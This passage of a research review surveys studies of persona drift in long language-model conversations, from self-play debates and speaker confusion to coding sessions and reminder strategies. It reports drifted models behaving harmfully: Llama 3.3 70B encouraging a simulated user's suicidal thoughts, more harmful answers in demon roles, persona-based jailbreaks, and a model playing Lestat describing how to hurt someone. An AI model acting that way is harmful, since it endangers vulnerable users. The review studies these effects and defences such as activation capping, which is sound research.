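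Information that a model carries forward in its own output may be especially fragile. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which a model writes down a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter far more than it damaged the processing of each item. The paper also cites earlier work that found models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation, so it is not safe to assume by default that they usually will.

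### When two models talk to each other

When a model writes both sides of a dialogue, no human brings the conversation back to normal. Ko and Geiping studied this with debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One speaker received reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. After a neutral opening message, the speakers talked for 20 turns. In self-play both speakers ran on the same model, and in mixed play they ran on different ones. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of its cost.

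The researchers converted each message into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect how the models talked more than what they talked about. In self-play, conversations that began similarly moved toward different regions depending on the model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins. In dynamics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in.

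Ko and Geiping's main measure, the basin separation score, uses vectors of each model's final messages. For a given model, the score is the mean squared distance between its vectors and those of the closest other model, divided by the mean squared distance of its own vectors from their average. They read a score above 1 as a sign that the basins are separate, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08.

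However, the score cannot be below 1. Expanding the squared distances gives

$$\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i,j}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2=W(A)+\frac1{n_B}\sum_j\lVert b_j-\mu_A\rVert^2$$

so the score is always 1 plus a quantity that cannot be negative. Two models whose final messages had the same centre and the same spread would score 2. A fairer reading of the scores therefore starts from 2, and four of the eight models fall short of it.

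| Model | Basin separation score | Spread across topics, last turn relative to first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

A score below 2 doesn't prove that two regions overlap, because groups of points can be spread out in most of the 384 dimensions and still be separate in a few. When Ko and Geiping used only the two dimensions in which self-play messages varied most, seven of the eight models scored above 2, and Nemotron scored 1.98. But another standard measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.066 when they grouped the endpoints by model.

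An attractor should also draw conversations on different topics closer together, but the last column of the table shows that this happened in only three of the eight models. In the other five, the conversations ended further apart than they began. They also kept moving away from their original topics, so 20 turns may be too few to show where they would settle, if anywhere.

The controls are better evidence that something specific to each model contributes. The models still moved toward different regions when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate format was not the cause. Repeating some conversations with three random seeds led to similar regions, and a different method of converting text to vectors gave the same broad pattern. The regions also matched differences in behaviour. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself about three times as much as the next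 model, while Grok stayed the most argumentative.

Across all the conversations, the models became friendlier and argued less. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, although the instructions had given the models opposing views. Their vocabulary shrank steadily. The overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to about 67% to 85% in GPT, Gemini and Nemotron conversations, but only to about 20% for Grok and Claude. GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model ended one debate about school uniforms by thanking and praising each other in nearly the same words, turn after turn.

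The best-known case of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" pattern, which Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, and used an extremely small vocabulary by the end. Ko and Geiping report a milder case in their own transcripts, where Claude Opus 4.5 went from refining its position in a debate about New Year's resolutions to sending messages such as "Stillness shared".

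One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. Suppose, for example, that the warmth of each assistant message is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the warmth of the message before it. If a human partner's messages stay at 0, the assistant's stay at 0.1. If the partner is a copy of the assistant, warmth rises toward 1, the value at which $w=0.1+0.9w$. This limit is ten times the warmth reached with the human, although the model is the same.

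The experimental setup may also contribute. Two people who had reached agreement and thanked each other would normally stop talking, but the program keeps prompting for another turn. Social filler made up about half of the content in GPT-4o mini's last few turns, compared with less than 2% in its first few. Human text has few examples of conversations that continue after there is nothing left to discuss, so some of these endings may be responses to an unnatural prefix.

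### Speakers who become each other

Simulated conversations can also fail because a model confuses the two speakers. In echoing, one speaker gradually takes on the other's language and views. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied this in conversations between a simulated client with a detailed persona and a problem, and a model that responds as an adviser or listener. It attributed part of the failure to how programs present the conversation history. Chat models learn that their own turns are labeled "assistant", so a model that plays the client can receive a history in which the labels don't match its role.

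Their solution is to store who said what and relabel the history for each speaker, so that its own messages are labelled "self" and the others "partner". The words and their order stay the same. They tested this with 50 personas, each used in three conversations of up to 20 messages. During each conversation they asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and compared the answers with those it gave before the conversation started. With relabelling, the answers changed less in all three models tested, and human reviewers found that echoing had disappeared.

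Changing the labels could not have had this effect if the models had been reliably tracking the speakers from the content. Some apparent changes of character are therefore errors about whose turn it is. In the running example, such an error could lead the assistant to describe sleepless nights as its own at turn 45, and that sentence would then count as evidence about the assistant.

### Failed prediction or a stable character

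If a model's conversations keep ending up in similar places, its predictions could be failing in a consistent way, or it could have a definite character that becomes clearer over time. An exact predictor with a broad range of personas would settle on different ones in different runs. If post-training had concentrated nearly all of its probability on one persona, its runs would end up in similar places, as Ko and Geiping's repeated runs did. Their neutral discussions also suggest a definite character, because the models' stated opinions levelled off at values that differed from model to model instead of becoming more and more extreme.

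The text itself often looks more like failure. A thoughtful person who likes to agree would not write nearly the same compliment in ten consecutive messages. If the model were continuing the recent pattern of the text and no longer working out what the character would say, we would expect praise that doesn't refer to anything in particular. The answer may differ between models, since Grok kept arguing while GPT-4o mini mostly exchanged thanks.

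Mixed play offers a partial test, because a stable character should survive a change of partner. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's final messages shifted from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's. Every model shifted, but Claude Haiku moved only 27% of the way on average, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Some movement is normal, since people also talk differently with different people. For safety, it matters whether honesty and care shift along with tone, but vectors that represent a message's overall content and style cannot separate the two.

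All the models in these conversations had been through post-training, so the results are limited evidence about prediction. If the training rewarded warmth and agreement, the mutual praise may come from it, amplified by a partner with the same habits. Running the same conversations with the corresponding base models would help distinguish the explanations. If the base models also fell into loops, the cause would probably be prediction from text the models wrote themselves. If they wandered between many kinds of speaker while the post-trained versions kept reaching the same one, post-training would be the more likely cause.

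## What long dialogues with real models show

Persona drift is a gradual change in the character a model displays as a conversation goes on. Researchers have recently measured it in chat models over conversations of fifteen to more than a thousand turns. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some measured a model's internal activity, others how well it kept up an assigned character, and others how it answered personal questions. The studies also vary the subject, length and author of the earlier turns, which helps in judging whether new combinations, length or the model's own text causes the drift.

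### Drift that follows the subject

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity as a vector while it answered a fixed set of questions. They also recorded its activity when it answered the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

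$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The projection of a reply's activity onto $v$ measures how close the model is to its default character. Replies in the role of a consultant or reviewer score high, while those in the role of a bard, ghost or hermit score low. When the researchers pushed a model's activity toward the low end, it more readily gave itself a human name or a birthplace.

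They then had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in their usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations about AI, they moved much further toward the low end. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of the three user models they talked to.

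Neither the number of turns nor the mere presence of the model's own turns can explain the difference, because all the conversations had the same turn limit and the model wrote half the turns in each. The result shows that some subjects cause more drift than others. It does not show that moving from one subject to another causes drift, because each conversation stayed within one of the four subjects.

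The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10). Positions tended to be high after requests for a checklist or a technical explanation, and low after emotional disclosures or demands to describe what being an AI is like. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

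That is plausible, but the regressions don't establish it. A message about grief usually follows other messages about grief, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. None of the reported regressions included the model's previous position as a predictor. A direct test would be to send the same message in a new chat and at turn 15, then compare the model's two positions.

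A low position is not necessarily a fault. A kind reply to someone in tears should sound less like a consultant's report, so part of the movement may be an appropriate change of tone. In a separate experiment with role-play prompts, a low position on the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with more harmful answers on the second. But distance from the Assistant doesn't identify which character has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

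Some of the replacements were dangerous. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user. Lu and colleagues countered such drift with activation capping, which raises a reply's projection to a threshold $\tau$ whenever it falls below it:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer and $v$ has length one. Capping activity at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. It also prevented the worst replies in the conversation with the distressed user. This suggests that the model could still predict a sensible assistant at that point in the dialogue but was predicting a different character. If the prefix had been too unfamiliar for the model to handle, restoring its activity along one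 direction would probably not have been enough.

### Assigned characters that fade

Another way to study drift is to assign a model a character and see how long the model stays in character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and others did this in 2024 and found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and others suggested that this happens because of attention decay, in which the opening instructions receive a shrinking share of attention as the conversation grows. However, their experiment had two models talk to each other, so it did not separate the effect of length from the models' effect on each other.

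A scripted user avoids that problem. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a series of 102 fixed user messages, more than in almost any real chat. The models were small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In "persona-directed" dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In "goal-oriented" dialogues, the user asked for unrelated things such as a shortbread recipe, a trip to Lyon and the causes of the Second World War. At ten points, the researchers copied the dialogue so far and added test questions to the end of the copy.

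In both types of dialogue, the models' replies showed less of the assigned character's knowledge and style as the dialogue went on, and mentioned being an AI more often. Their measured personality traits became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no assigned character. By the last round, an algorithm found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from the model's default ones. The models also refused harmful requests more often, moving toward the default rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, described how to hurt someone at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

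Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss remained significant at every size. The longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens and fit within every model's context window. The character faded more in the goal-oriented dialogues, and the differences between the two types of dialogue remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with the same number of tokens. Another model did most of the scoring. Its scores agreed well with a human rater's on refusals but only slightly on the general quality of answers.

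The results of both studies fit a pattern in which ordinary tasks move a model toward its default character, whatever character it was playing before, while emotional and introspective messages move it away. Many long dialogues therefore end up at the default, but not all of them do.

Post-training makes the default Assistant far more probable than a vampire, but this strong prior does not explain the fading well. A prior has the most influence at the start, before there is much evidence, and that is when these models played their characters best. Ninety replies in character should have made the character more probable. As in the martingale example, an exact Bayesian predictor's own sampled replies should not, on average, lower its confidence in the character. The user's messages can lower it, because a request for a shortbread recipe is more likely in a conversation with an assistant than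 with a vampire, but a long series of convincing vampire replies should outweigh that. The comparison is inexact because the models always chose their most probable token instead of sampling.

A better Bayesian explanation treats the speaker as an assistant playing a vampire, which is roughly what the instructions describe. The assistant then takes the place of the waluigi in Nardo's argument: replies in character are consistent with an assistant playing a role, but a single "as an AI" rules out a real vampire. How soon the assistant drops the role depends on what the model has learned about long role-play. On this account, the return to the default could be a reasonable prediction, though attention decay would produce a similar result.

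In the goal-oriented dialogues, the general quality of answers eventually fell even for models with no assigned character, so losing a character cannot explain their decline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that constant changes of subject may have distracted the models. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing harm from combining subjects. But the goal-oriented dialogues differed from the persona-directed ones in the kind of request as well as the number of subject changes, so the cause remains uncertain.

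Fading can happen in far fewer than a hundred rounds. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell by about 2.4 points per rating after the second rating, which implies that roughly 8 of the 20 points had been lost by the second rating.

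The fall is fastest at the start, so it does not look like an effect of the dialogue becoming too long. Some of it may be realistic, because a real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation moved on from lessons and homework. The study has no human conversations for comparison.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

The longest sessions come from software development. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from 29 donors, mostly from real programming work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, or 9,643 steps counting every message. At 12 points in the session, they asked the model a personal question in a copy that they then discarded, so the questions could not affect the original session.

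The five main questions were about the model as a programmer, for example which programming language it likes best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer in which the model said it had no preferences scored 3, and an unhedged "Python" scored 0. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text as long as the real session, minus the average score after the session itself. The table shows some of the results.

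| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The models showed almost no gap on simple factual questions, so they had not become generally confused. Ding and colleagues regard why Claude Opus 4.1 did not drift as a major open question. This may be partly because the model already expressed preferences freely after filler, which left little room for its score to fall.

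Drift also appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost no gap at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. In a larger test of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and became slightly smaller over thousands of further steps. In most tests, the model received a prefix of only about 30,000 characters, which is probably shorter than the 24,000-token running example, but untruncated prefixes gave a similar pattern.

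Another comparison suggests that earlier text can affect a model's score even when it is meaningless. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after a real session than with no earlier text, but only 0.20 points lower after a real session than after filler. If the two figures are comparable, filler alone lowers the score by about 0.48 points, or about 70% of the drop seen after a real session. The filler's length might explain this, but so might its strangeness. Replacing it with a long, coherent article would help separate the two.

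The measured drift depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the primary judge found an average gap of 0.17, while five judges from different model families together found only 0.04 and disagreed about the sign. A measurement without a judge showed a clearer effect. When asked for a single command, four Claude models gave answers 4.5 to 7.3 times as long after a real session as after filler, even when both answers passed the format check. Newer models vary widely. In a September 2026 test, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

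These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant, because Lu and colleagues measured activity while a model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question and scored the answer. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis, its answers to the personal questions did not score any better, so a model can remain a typical assistant by one measure while drifting by the other.

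It is debatable whether an unhedged "Python" is an error. A speaker who has just made hundreds of direct technical judgements in a coding session might reasonably name a favourite language. Scrambled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the correct one, so the models seem to have picked up a general way of speaking from such transcripts rather than something about the particular session.

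The tested models did not write these transcripts. One appendix describes the main session as a Sonnet 4.5 session, so that model may have read something close to its own text, but its gap was not unusual. Ding and colleagues state that they have not tested drift from a model's own transcript for their 23 models. Their results therefore concern how models respond to an assistant's earlier turns in the prefix, not how errors in a model's own turns build up.

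### What reminders and compaction do

Coding agents keep a session within limits through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Compaction showed little sign of resetting the model's character, even though it removes most of the old text. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02).

This is weaker evidence about length than it seems. In the main session, the second measurement came 100 steps after each compaction, and the coding text added in those steps could have caused drift again. If the model saw only a limited part of the session, much of the older text may also have been missing from its context at both measurements. A better test would be to ask the model the same question immediately before and after the summary replaced the full text, with nothing else changed.

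A reminder had a much larger effect. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens in which the user tells the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and then has it practise giving a bare command. In one test on Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the effect comes from any short, disciplined exchange. Giving the instruction before the session and again just before the question worked slightly better, raising the score to 2.99.

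The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the judge then rewards the model for saying so. On tasks with strict output formats that the reminder did not mention, the model passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% after an unrelated exchange and 82.1% with no insertion. The reminder made the model follow the instruction it contained, but on these other tasks it had no measurable advantage over an unrelated exchange. The near-perfect scores still show that information in a short, recent exchange can override a long transcript.

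Leins and colleagues compared reminders for the student character. Some arrived on a fixed schedule and others only after the symptom score had moved too far from its first value. These reminders contained either the full description of the character or a brief request to remember it. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote specific instructions for correcting the difference.

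| Reminder | Typical number | First score | Last score | Reduction in later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Brief request, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Brief request, after drift | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, after drift | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

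The last column gives the reduction in the rate of decline after the second rating, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Sending reminders only after drift appeared had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Specific instructions worked best by far, but each one gave the model new information about its own behaviour, so a character that needs them is following directions more than it is remaining stable.

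The effects also lasted for different lengths of time. The reminder to be an AI without preferences still worked about 100 messages later, while the student's symptoms dropped again whenever the student went a while without a reminder. One reason may be that the program deleted each of the student's reminders after a single reply, so it could not serve as evidence for later replies. Another may be that post-training already favours the behaviour described in the first reminder, but not the behaviour described in the student's reminders.

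### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Drift in a long conversation could come from an unfamiliar combination of subjects, the conversation's length, the model's own earlier text, or post-training. A test to separate these causes would change one and hold the others fixed.

| Comparison | Likely cause if the results differ | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar or new combination of subjects, at the same length | Combination | Single subjects compared with one another |
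| The same content in many turns or few | Length | Compaction, with new text added before the second measurement |
| The model's own earlier turns or another writer's | Feedback from its own text | Each kind of transcript in separate studies |
| Base model or its post-trained version, on the same dialogue | Post-training | Internal directions and short completions |

To test whether combining subjects causes drift, researchers could mix subjects that don't cause it on their own. If 20 turns of debugging and 20 turns of cooking each leave a model near its default, but 20 turns of alternating between them move it away, neither subject alone can be responsible. Mixing debugging with grief is a poor first test because grief causes drift by itself. The goal-oriented dialogues mixed many harmless subjects, but the researchers did not compare them with equally long dialogues on each subject alone.

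An experiment could test the effect of length by presenting the same facts either in a long conversation or in one opening message. In related work, according to Ding and colleagues, Laban and others found that models "get lost" in multi-turn conversations where the requests leave out important details. That result concerns whether models do a task correctly, not whether the speaker's character changes. Condensing a conversation also removes evidence about the speaker, since a summary of twenty patient replies shows less of that patience than the replies do. The summary would have to describe how the assistant behaved as well as what it said.

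Swapping transcripts between models could separate the effect of a model's own text from that of a bad transcript. Two models would each talk to the same scripted user, and then each would answer the same final question twice, once after each transcript. If both answered badly after the first model's transcript, something in that transcript would be the cause. If each answered badly only after its own, feedback from its own text would be a more likely cause. Repeating the test with assistant turns written by people would show whether human text leads to fewer bad answers, if the turns contained the same information.

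The vampire and student roles faded in dialogues where the models wrote their own turns. Without a comparison to the same dialogues in another writer's words, we can't tell whether self-generation made the fading worse. The running-total experiment and the debates between copies of one model also lacked this comparison.

Comparisons with base models are the most important for the safety argument and the least developed. Lu and colleagues fed base Gemma the replies its post-trained version had written and found that roles varied along nearly the same main directions in both models. When they pushed two base models toward the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists and consultants. So the base models already represented something like a helpful professional. But they didn't test whether a base model would keep predicting that professional through a long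 dialogue.

Researchers could test a base model without making it act as an assistant by giving it a finished dialogue as a document and measuring the probabilities it assigns to several possible next replies. They could then run the same test on its post-trained version. If both models made the same error, such as assigning too much probability to a confession of loneliness, the error would probably predate post-training. Without this comparison, results from post-trained assistants are only indirect evidence about how well base models predict.

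### The three phases of the running example

During the first 29 turns, the assistant should stay close to its default while it works on the date bug, but its answers to personal questions may change. Ding and colleagues asked the model, among other things, whether it had ever debugged a really frustrating problem. In a small test without an introductory sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 after filler and 0.00 after a real session, over ten answers each. A "yes" would be partly true after so much debugging, but the assistant could easily go from there to remembering a bug from its last job, as in the earlier example.

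The open models drifted most in conversations like the distressed phase that begins at turn 30. This phase lasts 20 turns, longer than any whole conversation in that study, so the published curves do not show how far a model would have drifted by turn 49. Familiar words and emotions are not enough to make this phase safe, and a drifting assistant could do the most harm here, as the conversation with the suicidal user shows.

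At turn 50, the user asks for the kind of self-description that moved the open models away from the Assistant. If the latest message matters most, the model's position should change abruptly at turns 30 and 50 instead of sinking steadily. It should also recover quickly if the user returns to the date bug at turn 61. A slow recovery would mean the earlier conversation was still affecting the model's predictions.

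One could also ask the assistant the same question directly after turn 29, without the 20 turns of distress. The two answers should differ in tone and in how they describe the conversation, because an assistant that has just spent 20 turns comforting someone has more to describe. But the assistant should make the same claims about whether it will remember the user tomorrow, since the facts about its memory are the same in both versions.
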